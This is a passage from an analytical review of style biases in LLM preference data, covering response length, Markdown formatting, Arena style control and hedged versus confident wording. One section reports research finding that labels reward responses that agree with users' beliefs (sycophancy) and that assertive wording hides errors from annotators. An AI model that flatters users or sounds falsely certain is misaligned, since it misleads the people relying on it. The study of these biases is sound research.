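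Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, take the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. That may be true, but the datasets differ in several other ways:

- Responses are three times as long in HelpSteer2, at 1,493 characters on average compared with 497. Annotators probably saw fewer responses that were too short to be useful.
- A single model wrote all the responses in the first dataset. HelpSteer2 drew on three generations of Nvidia's models, on Mixtral and, for 5.9% of responses, on human writers.
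- For some HelpSteer2 responses, Nvidia set the desired attributes, which can include verbosity, at random. This can produce long responses that have no reason to be better than short ones.
- The first dataset's prompts were business tasks, many with long source documents. Most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.
- At least three annotators rated each response in HelpSteer2, instead of one, and they rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other.

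Any of these changes could have weakened the correlation, so the drop doesn't show that annotators had learned to ignore length.

Correctness may explain why verbosity correlated with helpfulness in the first dataset. Wang and colleagues report that ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness has a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it explains 72.7% (0.8525²) by itself, and the other three ratings add only 0.3 percentage points. Among responses that annotators rated equally correct, therefore, verbosity had almost no linear association with helpfulness.

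This is less surprising given that correctness was defined as including all the pertinent facts as well as avoiding errors, and a very short response is likely to leave something out. Longer responses may have seemed more helpful mainly because they were more complete. However, the same annotator gave all the ratings for a response, and a long response may have looked more correct than it was. Separating these explanations would require an independent check of the facts.

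These correlations also differ from the other figures in the main table because they compare responses across prompts. If hard prompts lead to long responses with low ratings and easy prompts lead to short responses with high ratings, the correlations would hide a preference for the longer of two responses to the same prompt. HelpSteer2 has a slight tendency in this direction, since ratings fall as prompts get longer (a correlation of −0.08). Wang and colleagues later released direct preferences for the same responses, which are better suited to a comparison with WebGPT or Arena because each one is between two responses to the same prompt.

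### Too short or too long

One possible reason for the weaker correlation in HelpSteer2 is that extra length matters most when responses are short. An experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this idea. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts once concisely and once in detail, and 25 tech industry workers compared these versions with the benchmark's usual GPT-4 responses. The workers preferred the concise version in 10.8% of comparisons, far below an even split, and the detailed version in 61.6%, moderately above it.

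Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with reference responses in the same length range as the version under test. The concise version's win rate rose to 29.6%, and the detailed version's fell to 56.0%. Both rates moved about halfway to 50%, so length, or the content that came with it, seems to explain about half of each result. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 wrote the new references to fit a word limit, which may also have changed their quality.

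The detailed responses presumably contained more information, unlike the padded responses that people preferred in only 33.7% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. People can like longer responses for the information they add and still dislike padding. How often the longer response wins in a preference dataset therefore depends on how much of the extra length is information and how much is padding.

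### A survey of 14 datasets

Hu and colleagues also compared the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in 14 preference datasets from Hugging Face. They found that chosen responses are generally longer, which they describe as a length bias in human preference labeling. But the labels come directly from human judgments, ratings or votes in only four of the 14 datasets.

| Origin of the labels | Datasets in the survey |
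|---|---|
| Human judgments or ratings | WebGPT comparisons, HelpSteer, Chatbot Arena |
| Votes | SHP |
| Collections of several datasets | Preference 700K, PreMix, Combined |
| Language models or reward models | Two versions of UltraFeedback, Policy1.4b, Prometheus2, ElixLatent |
| The way the pairs were built | AnthropicHH, HC3 |

The name AnthropicHH is misleading because this version of HH-RLHF replaces the responses that crowdworkers chose with new ones from GPT-4. The length of its "chosen" responses therefore reflects how GPT-4 writes. HC3 contains answers by human experts and by ChatGPT to the same questions. It was made for comparing the two and doesn't record anyone's preference, even when one side is treated as chosen.

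The survey also counts some pairs more than once, because Preference 700K is the RLHFlow collection, which already contains SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues found that preferred responses in this collection are 19% longer than the others, but that average doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the human labels. The survey is good evidence that reward models often learn from data in which longer responses win, but it adds little evidence about people beyond the individual figures for WebGPT, SHP and Arena.

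### Where the difference is large

Few of the figures can be compared directly. The four longer-wins rates that reflect human choices among all pairs are comparable, and they differ by less than seven points: 55.7% for WebGPT, 58.9% for the early helpful part of HH-RLHF, 59.6% for Stack Exchange and 62.3% for SHP. The percentage differences in average length are also comparable and vary more widely, from 5% for HH-RLHF and 8% for TL;DR to 20% for Arena. HelpSteer2 has the weakest association, but on a measure not used for the other datasets.

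The variety of the responses is one likely reason for these differences. WebGPT's answers came from one model and HH-RLHF's from one developer, while the texts in SHP, Stack Exchange and Arena came from many writers or many models. Responses from more varied sources can differ more in both length and quality, so the two can more easily correlate.

HelpSteer2 suggests that comparing responses from different sources isn't enough to produce a preference for length. The two responses to each of its prompts always came from different sources, yet helpfulness had almost no correlation with length. Its annotators followed detailed guidelines and rated correctness and verbosity separately, whereas Arena's visitors could vote for any reason. UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored several qualities first, also has a smaller length gap than Arena. Asking judges to consider specific qualities may therefore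 weaken the influence of length, although no experiment here changed the instructions while keeping the responses the same.

HelpSteer3 could help separate the two explanations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, each between two of 17 models that range from 2 billion parameters to hundreds of billions. Like Arena, the dataset covers a wide variety of models, but its annotators followed guidelines like those for HelpSteer2. They should prefer longer responses about as strongly as Arena's annotators do if variety matters more, and less strongly if instructions do.

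The average response length in HelpSteer3, 1,695 characters, combines preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't show whether preferred responses are longer. An analysis should treat the code comparisons separately because their responses are the longest, averaging 2,101 characters, and the annotation guidelines include checking whether the code has enough comments, which builds in an advantage for longer responses.

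PRISM would be a useful second test because it includes 21 models and its participants scored their own conversations. If either explanation is right, its labels should look more like Arena's than HelpSteer2's.

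## Lists, bold text, headings and emoji in chosen responses

Chat models format their responses in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark formatting. Two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, hash signs at the start of a line make a heading, and a dash or a number starts a list item. A program can find formatting by searching the stored text for these characters. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the bold text, italics, headings, numbered items, bullet points and code blocks in each response.

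Simple searches for Markdown symbols miscount formatting, because a hash sign also starts a comment in Python code and a list without bullets or numbers looks like a series of short paragraphs. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a more careful method, which parses the document's structure before counting its Markdown elements. The report covers Showdown, the company's site for comparing chat models, where users see Markdown as formatted text. A count of bold phrases measures what judges saw only if the interface displayed those phrases as bold. On a site that showed the raw characters, judges would see asterisks instead.

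Most older datasets contain too little formatting to show whether annotators prefer it. Language models not yet trained for chat tend to write plain text, and a 35-token summary has no room for headings. In the RLHFlow collection of 700,000 pairs, which includes HH-RLHF, SHP and HelpSteer, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 2.40% of chosen responses and 1.74% of rejected ones. At most 4.1% of the pairs can therefore have bold text in only one response, so a weak association in such data is little evidence about what annotators like.

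### Formatting in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena is more informative because its responses come from newer models. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the chosen and rejected responses in their 49,865 Arena pairs contained each feature. One feature was an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here are five countries".

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in points | Lowest possible win rate on discordant pairs |
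|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 38.84% | 31.67% | 7.17 | 55% |
| Bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% | 3.07 | 63% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.52% | 15.77% | 2.75 | 54% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.30% | 6.45% | 0.85 | 53% |
| Links | 1.20% | 1.08% | 0.12 | 53% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 0.11 | 54% |

The last column follows from the two shares. If no pair had bold text in both responses, the response with bold text would have won 7.61 / (7.61 + 4.54), or 63%, of the discordant pairs. Any pairs with bold text in both responses would raise the rate.

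Lists have the largest percentage-point difference between chosen and rejected responses, mainly because they are common. Their minimum win rate is lower than that of bold text, although the actual rates may be close. Two models that answer the same prompt will often both write a list. If both did so in 20% of pairs, the response with a list would have won 62% of the pairs in which only one response had a list.

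The differences for links and emoji are only about 60 and 55 responses out of nearly 50,000, so chance could explain much of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for either. GPT-4's choices in AlpacaEval also show a much larger gap for bold text, which appears in 42.8% of preferred responses and 16.8% of the others.

These shares may also reflect differences in length and model quality, and formatting habits differ from model to model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that ChatGPT tends to put the key point of each numbered item in bold and to add headings, while Claude often uses plain lists and writes many responses with no bold text or headings. If visitors preferred ChatGPT's responses for their content, bold text would still appear more often among the chosen ones.

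### How style control works

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024) as a method for separating a model's strength from its style.

The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, but with a score β for each chat model rather than for each response. A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes. It has one variable per chat model, which for each vote is +1 if that model was on the left, −1 if it was on the right and 0 otherwise.

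Style control adds four variables that describe the two responses: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, list elements and bold elements. Each variable starts as a relative difference:

(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Dividing by the sum makes the same length gap count for more when responses are short. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens have a relative difference of 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens have a relative difference of 0.33. The formula is cruder for formatting, because comparing one list item with none gives the same value as comparing twenty with none.

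LMSYS then normalizes the differences, so that their coefficients can be compared, and fits everything together:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is a normalized style difference, and each γ is the change in log-odds associated with a one-unit increase in z. The scores β already account for each model's average strength, so the style coefficients depend mainly on how a model's results vary with the style of its responses. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would rank if their responses had the same length and formatting.

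LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with formatting alone and with both. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone.

| Regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2024, length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
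| 2025, with emoji and tone added | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, a response that is one normalized unit longer than its competitor has a σ(0.249), or 56.2%, chance of winning if the two models are equally strong and the responses have the same formatting. With a lead of two units, the chance is 62.2%. LMSYS doesn't say what one unit is in tokens. If one unit were a relative difference of 0.3, a response of 260 tokens, for example, would be one unit longer than a response of 140.

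The same calculation gives much smaller effects for formatting. A response that is one unit higher in lists, headings and bold text together, but no longer than the other response, would win 51.8% of the time.

### How much of the formatting association remains

When the regression controls for model identity but not length, the three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211. Controlling for length as well reduces the total to 0.074, about a third of that. The coefficient for lists falls the most, from 0.111 to 0.031. The length coefficient hardly changes when formatting is added. Most of the apparent preference for lists on Arena in 2024 could therefore have been a preference for longer responses, or for whatever the extra length contained.

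The rankings show the same overlap. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th place when LMSYS controlled for either length or formatting alone, and to 18th, only three places lower, when it controlled for both. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 8th with the formatting control alone but only to 10th with both, probably because the formatting coefficients had included some of the effect of length.

Movva and colleagues estimate an effect of +19 points for Markdown on Arena, controlling for length but not for which model wrote each response. Some of the effect may reflect stronger models using more Markdown.

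Bold text is more strongly associated with winning on Compar:IA, a French site, than on Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that a lead of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 27.0% when model identity was fixed. Adjusting for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks as well reduced the increase to 19.0%, which corresponds to a win rate of 54.3% between equally strong models. For lists, the increase in the odds fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. These regressions don't yet include length, so the fairest comparison is with Arena's formatting-only fit, where one unit of bold text raised the odds by about 6% and one unit of lists by about 12%.

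The results from the two sites differ on whether bold text or lists matter more. The sites also differ in language, visitors and models, so it isn't clear why. On both sites, formatting features overlap, so an analysis of only one feature will attribute the others' effects to it. *What Wins a Vote?* also tested whether combinations of features, such as bold text in a response with headings, had extra influence, and found no sign that they did. Controlling for formatting changed the ratings little overall (the ratings with and without the control have a correlation of 0.985), though some models moved.

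Another way to account for model strength is to look only at votes between models of similar strength. Andy Liu (2026) did this with a release of 140,000 Arena votes, using 11 text features such as word count, bold text and bullet points. Across about 98,000 usable votes, these features alone ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Extra bullet points slightly lowered the chance of winning.

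When the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the accuracy of predicting the winner from style fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% from knowing which models were competing. The coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraph structure and bullet points became more important.

Length probably matters more between equally good models than that drop suggests. A model's overall win rate already includes any advantage it gets from long responses. If a wordy model and a terse one have the same win rate, and length helps, the wordy one must be weaker in other respects. In a vote between them, its weaker content would partly cancel the advantage of its length. Style control avoids this problem by estimating the effects of model strength and style together.

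*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) controls for more than any of these analyses, including the judged accuracy of each response, its length and the model that wrote it. The average effects of formatting are small: 0.06 per standard deviation of bold text, 0.03 for bulleted lists and 0.02 for numbered ones. If these are log-odds like the coefficients above, one standard deviation more bold text corresponds to a win rate of 51.5%. Accuracy matters far more, since a response that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats one that scores 3 in 73% of cases.

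The average effects are small, but users differ widely. The effect of bold text varies across users with a standard deviation of 0.26, more than four times its average. If those effects follow a bell curve, about four users in ten dislike bold text. Users differ even more about links, tables and emoji, and 46% of them dislike emoji. Chen and colleagues found a coefficient of only −0.004 for emoji on Arena, which is more likely to reflect opposing preferences that cancel out than indifference to emoji.

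### Estimates since 2024

Arena's coefficients changed little between August 2024 and April 2025. The length coefficient fell from 0.249 to 0.238, and every formatting coefficient stayed at or below 0.03. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

The gap in exclamation marks may exist because visitors were responding to tone rather than punctuation. In the 2025 regression, very positive responses had a coefficient of 0.029 and neutral ones −0.026, and enthusiastic responses tend to contain exclamation marks.

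The most recent estimates using Arena's method come from *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected its own votes in stages and fitted each stage separately.

| Votes | Length | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage (95% interval) | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| Another stage (95% interval) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
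| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Both length estimates are compatible with Arena's value. For bold text, one stage shows an effect about as large as Arena's length effect, and the other shows none. The intervals are wide because there are too few votes to tell whether the preference for bold text has changed since 2024.

### What the regression can't separate

A model's score represents its average strength, but its responses vary in quality. If its longer responses are also its better ones, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make a response longer and more likely to be correct. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* adds a measure of accuracy, which helps, but a list can also make a correct response more complete or easier to follow, and accuracy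 doesn't capture that.

The method also works only if each model varies its style. If one model always used bold text and another never did, it would be impossible to tell from votes between them whether the first won because of its formatting or its content. On Showdown, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini come close to this. Scale AI found that they did not consistently produce Markdown when accessed through the API and tended to rank low. Controlling for Markdown moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. This adjustment assumes that formatting would help o3 as much as it helps other models, which can't be checked from the votes if o3 rarely formats its responses.

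Showdown's regression also includes loading time, and users preferred the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that the regression may omit a variable correlated with both slow loading and better responses. Omitted variables could also affect the coefficients for length and formatting, where a positive value is easier to accept because it seems less surprising.

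A single coefficient also averages over different kinds of prompts. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, winning responses to some prompts, but not others, tend to be long and contain lists, bold text, tables and links. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site stopped using style control by default for its web-search rankings because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

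The regression can adjust only for features that someone thought to include. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases it had noticed in votes collected during ordinary chat sessions. One favored the response on the left, and the other favored models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

An experiment could settle more of this by showing people the same response with and without its formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. Zhang and colleagues built 200 suitable pairs for each feature, such as bold text or lists, by removing only that feature from a response. But they used the pairs to test language models and reward models, not people.

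## Confident and hedged wording in chosen responses

Assertive wording states a claim as certain, while hedged wording marks doubt or limits the claim, with phrases such as "I think" or "it may be". Both terms describe how a response presents its claims, whether or not those claims are true. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the assertiveness of a text from the model's internal certainty, which is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Readers see only the wording, so they can easily trust an answer that begins "it is certain that" even when the model assigned it a low probability.

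A response without phrases such as "I'm certain" can sound almost as confident as one with them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, call phrases that express certainty strengtheners and phrases that express doubt weakeners. A response with neither is a plain statement. They showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked them whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 89.4% of the time, on plain statements 86.3% and on answers with weakeners 9.5%.

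The following answers to "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" show the difference between a response's wording and its other properties. Two are adapted from examples in the same paper.

| Answer | Wording | Correct | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Port Vila." | Assertive | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm sure the capital is Luganville." | Assertive | No | Yes |
| "I'm not certain, but maybe it's Port Vila." | Hedged | Yes | Yes |
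| "I can't answer questions about geography." | No claim about Vanuatu | – | No |

The hedged answer is still direct because it names a city immediately. A response that began with the history of Vanuatu would be indirect, however confident it sounded. The refusal contains no hedge. Another non-answer, "I'm not sure, you could look it up", does contain one, but an annotator who rejects it may object more to the missing answer than to the doubt. Vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues study in reward models, also differs from hedging. "Port Vila is an important city in Vanuatu" is assertive but leaves unclear whether Port Vila is the capital.

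Agreement with the user depends on the prompt as well as the response. The wrong answer would agree with the user if they had written "I think it's Luganville", but without that remark there would be no stated opinion for it to agree with.

It is reasonable to prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one because it is more useful, but a wrong answer is better with a warning that it may be wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore proposes that an unbiased reward model should score plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. Labels that favor confident wording are mistaken only where they depart from this order, and checking that requires knowing which answers were correct.

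### Why assertiveness is harder to measure than length

A program can count words exactly, but a person or a model has to judge assertiveness. The simplest substitute for that judgment is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "perhaps", "might" and "unclear", and confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely". Its program ignores a match if a word like "not" appears within the three preceding tokens, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident.

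Word lists still don't capture how a phrase is used. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) includes a preference pair in which a user asks for flavorings to mix with beef patties. The chosen response begins "I think you'll find it interesting" and then says that people have used mayonnaise and mustard. A search for "I think" would count this as a hedge, although the phrase casts no doubt on the claim about mayonnaise.

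Human judges understand such phrases better, but they don't always agree. In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, fourteen coders scored 800 texts for assertiveness, and individual coders' scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average score. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), individual annotators matched the agreed category of certainty between 79% and 93% of the time.

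Random errors of this kind make an association look weaker. Suppose the more assertive response wins 60% of pairs, but a judge identifies it correctly in only 85% of them. If the errors are unrelated to which response was chosen, the measured win rate would be 57%. Errors can also exaggerate an association. A judge who thinks good responses sound confident will find more assertiveness in chosen responses, even when their wording is no different.

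Another problem is that hedged responses in older datasets often fail to answer the question. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found a single feature that combined expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question, with a length-controlled effect of −14 points. This effect doesn't measure how annotators would treat a response that hedged and then answered the question well. They also found that definitive wording had a negative effect in PRISM and a positive one on Reddit.

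Controlling for length could make the apparent penalty for hedging either larger or smaller, because hedges add words to an answer but a non-answer is often short.

### Authoritative tone and agreement in HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the association between tone and existing labels. They took 15,000 random pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and relevance. One feature was "authoritative and assertive", which the prompt described as confident, commanding or forceful writing that may lack nuance. GPT-4 could also judge the responses about equal on any feature.

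A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated how well the features, coded as +1, −1 or 0, predicted which response the crowdworkers chose. "Bayesian" means that the analysis starts from a prior assumption, here that each feature's effect is probably close to zero, and updates it with the data. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels in 1,000 held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset (around 72%).

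No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An authoritative tone and matching the user's beliefs were among the strongest positive predictors. A response that differed from the other only in one of these features would therefore be chosen at most about 56% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sixth of the data left out each time, and again with individual features removed. Matching the user's beliefs was always one of the most predictive features, but authoritativeness was more predictive in some runs. The data therefore don't show which of the two matters more.

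The 56% comes from a regression that holds constant many qualities an authoritative response might also have, including whether it is persuasive, informative and well supported. It can't be compared directly with early helpful data from HH-RLHF, where the longer response won 58.9% of the time, because that figure has no controls. An uncontrolled win rate for authoritative responses could be much higher. The regression's prior also reduces the estimates slightly. The reduction would be about 0.7 points for a feature that differed in every pair and was unrelated to the others, and larger for a rarer feature.

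The figure for matching beliefs combines separate features for views the user stated and views the user implied. Their estimated effects were negatively correlated, so the analysis could not reliably separate them. The regression also included truthfulness, so the result suggests that agreeing with the user made a response more likely to be chosen even when GPT-4 rated both responses equally truthful.

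Sharma and colleagues also collected new judgments on prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a convincing response that agreed with the user and a truthful one that explained the mistake. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

This experiment doesn't give a label-level correlation, and it tests something different from the HH-RLHF analysis. Its judges were not the people who held the mistaken belief, so it measures whether a persuasive falsehood can fool a third party. In HH-RLHF, the crowdworker who wrote the prompt also picked the response, and could be pleased to see their own opinion repeated.

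### Hedging phrases in four datasets

Zhou and colleagues also studied existing labels, but they searched for specific phrases instead of asking a model to judge the tone. They collected the phrases by asking nine language models to answer exam questions and express their certainty, then sorted them by hand into 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners. They searched for these phrases in the WebGPT comparisons, the summary comparisons, HH-RLHF and a synthetic dataset of instructions.

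| Phrases | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Weakeners, which express uncertainty, and strengtheners, which express certainty, were both slightly more common in rejected texts. Zhou and colleagues had expected annotators to prefer strengtheners, but concluded that annotators have a bias against uncertainty but none in favor of explicit certainty. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Plain texts also beat texts with strengtheners 9% more often than they lost to them.

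The differences are small. The shares in the table imply that the text without a weakener won at least 52.9% of discordant pairs, by the same calculation as for bold text on Arena. If the 9% gap between plain texts and texts with weakeners is in percentage points, plain texts won about 54.5% of those comparisons. Because weakeners are rare, their correlation with being chosen across all pairs is only about −0.02, compared with 0.11 for greater length in WebGPT.

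Pooling makes these figures hard to attribute to any one group of annotators. The synthetic dataset doesn't contain human preferences. HH-RLHF probably dominates the average because it is much larger than the other two sources. It also includes harmlessness comparisons, where annotators could prefer a hesitant, evasive response because it does no harm. The phrase lists come from answers to exam questions and may miss much of the hedging in casual conversation or Reddit summaries.

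Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that was trained on these four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with the start of an answer, such as "I think it's". Its average scores were 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the average scores for strengtheners and weakeners corresponds to a 94% chance of preferring the strengthener. But the test texts stopped before naming a city, unlike the complete responses in the training data, so the scores may not carry over to whole answers. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on actual answers and still found that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

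Models trained with human feedback show a similar pattern in their own writing. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, Zhou and colleagues found that base models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while versions trained with reinforcement learning did the opposite.

### Asking models to sound certain or unsure

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected new judgments on responses whose tone they had changed, so their results don't measure how tone correlates with the labels in any existing preference dataset. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. A baseline had no such instruction.

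Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 1,500 responses from 1 to 5, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity.

The 0.68 correlation is a poor guide to preferences in ordinary data. The instructions created unusually large differences in tone, which tend to raise a correlation. The question about assertiveness also asked how persuasive the response was, and people may find a response persuasive because it is good. Comparing the instructions avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on those ratings. Responses written to sound authoritative scored slightly higher for quality than the baseline, and responses written to sound uncertain scored lowest.

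Even that comparison doesn't isolate wording, because the instruction to sound uncertain also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Anyone who wanted the sloe gin recipe would mark that response down for its content.

The error ratings give clearer evidence that tone has an effect. Hosking and colleagues themselves checked a sample of responses for errors and compared their findings with the crowdworkers' judgments. The figures below exclude refusals. An inconsistency means the response misrepresented information in the request.

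| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the responses became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers marked about half as many errors as the researchers did in the uncertain responses, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. They were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so relying on memory alone doesn't explain the gap.

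The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 responses per instruction. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance, so the data don't establish that authoritative responses contained more errors. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers for authoritative responses is much too large to be due to chance. The uncertain responses also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

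Complexity had no comparable effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. They marked factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded responses and 4.4% of complex ones, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

These results suggest one way preference labels could come to favor confident wording even if annotators don't like a confident tone. An annotator who wants the more accurate response may choose the assertive one because its mistakes are harder to notice.

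### Arena votes and machine labels

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study of existing votes from Arena, where the responses come from stronger models than those in HH-RLHF. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to judge which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those judgments with the votes.

| Trait | Strength |
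|---|---|
| More structured formatting | +0.17 |
| More verbose | +0.16 |
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident statements | +0.10 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |

Findeis and colleagues calculate the strength of a trait by multiplying q, the share of pairs in which the responses differ in the trait, by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. They set chance agreement at 50%, so kappa equals 2w − 1, where w is the win rate of the response with more of the trait. Strength is therefore q × (2w − 1), the same formula as the difference in the trait's share between chosen and rejected responses.

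A strength of 0.10 for confident statements could mean a win rate of 60% if half the pairs differed in confidence, or 55% if all of them did. A strength of −0.05 for acknowledging uncertainty would mean a win rate of 45% if half the pairs differed in whether they acknowledged it, or 25% if a tenth did.

Measuring refusals and avoidance separately from uncertainty improves on older analyses, but the traits can still overlap, since a response that declines to answer may count as all three. The figures also don't control for length. A regression that included refusal, avoidance, uncertainty and length would show how much of the penalty remains for a response that answers the question but expresses doubt.

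With machine-made labels, the preferred responses can instead be the more hedged ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, rated responses to images. In pairs whose lengths differed by at most 15%, preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones.

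That ratio overstates how many responses were affected. At least one hedge appeared in 60.6% of preferred responses and 55.5% of rejected ones, a ratio of only 1.09. Forms of "suggest" were among the most common hedges, and in image descriptions they often introduce an extra inference, for example that long shadows suggest late afternoon. GPT-4V may have been rewarding the inference rather than the caution. Having people judge the same pairs would show whether the different result comes from the machine judge or from the task of describing images.

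## Preferences that reverse from one dataset to another

A style feature that correlates with being chosen in one preference dataset can correlate with being rejected in another. Movva and colleagues found several such reversals across seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit comments from a later version of SHP. They first identified the ways in which a dataset's responses differ, then tested which of those differences predict the label, whereas most researchers who study style choose in advance which features to measure.

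### From pairs of responses to features in words

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. It then subtracts one response's embedding from the other's to get a difference d, in which what the two responses share largely cancels out.

The numbers in d mean nothing to a reader. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses d into a short code z and then tries to rebuild it:

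z = S(W d), d̂ = V z

The network learns the matrices W and V so that d̂ is as close to d as possible. The code z has 32 entries. The step S keeps the strongest, about four per pair on average, and sets the rest to zero. With so few entries available, each tends to represent a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response using a list where the other uses prose. Each entry is one feature, and its sign shows which response has more of it.

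A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in a phrase how the responses differ. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. Another model checks the descriptions by reading 300 other pairs and marking which response fits each description better, or that neither does. The description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values is kept only if that correlation is statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset have a description that passes.

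The last step is the logistic regression described earlier, which gives each feature a length-controlled effect on the label.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies within pairs, and an expressed preference if it predicts the label. Finding measurable preferences doesn't require labels, so developers can check whether their responses differ in the ways they care about before paying anyone to compare them.

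The distinction matters most when a correlation is zero. If both responses in every pair of a dataset contain a list, the difference in list use between chosen and rejected responses is zero, even if the annotators would have picked a list over prose nine times out of ten.

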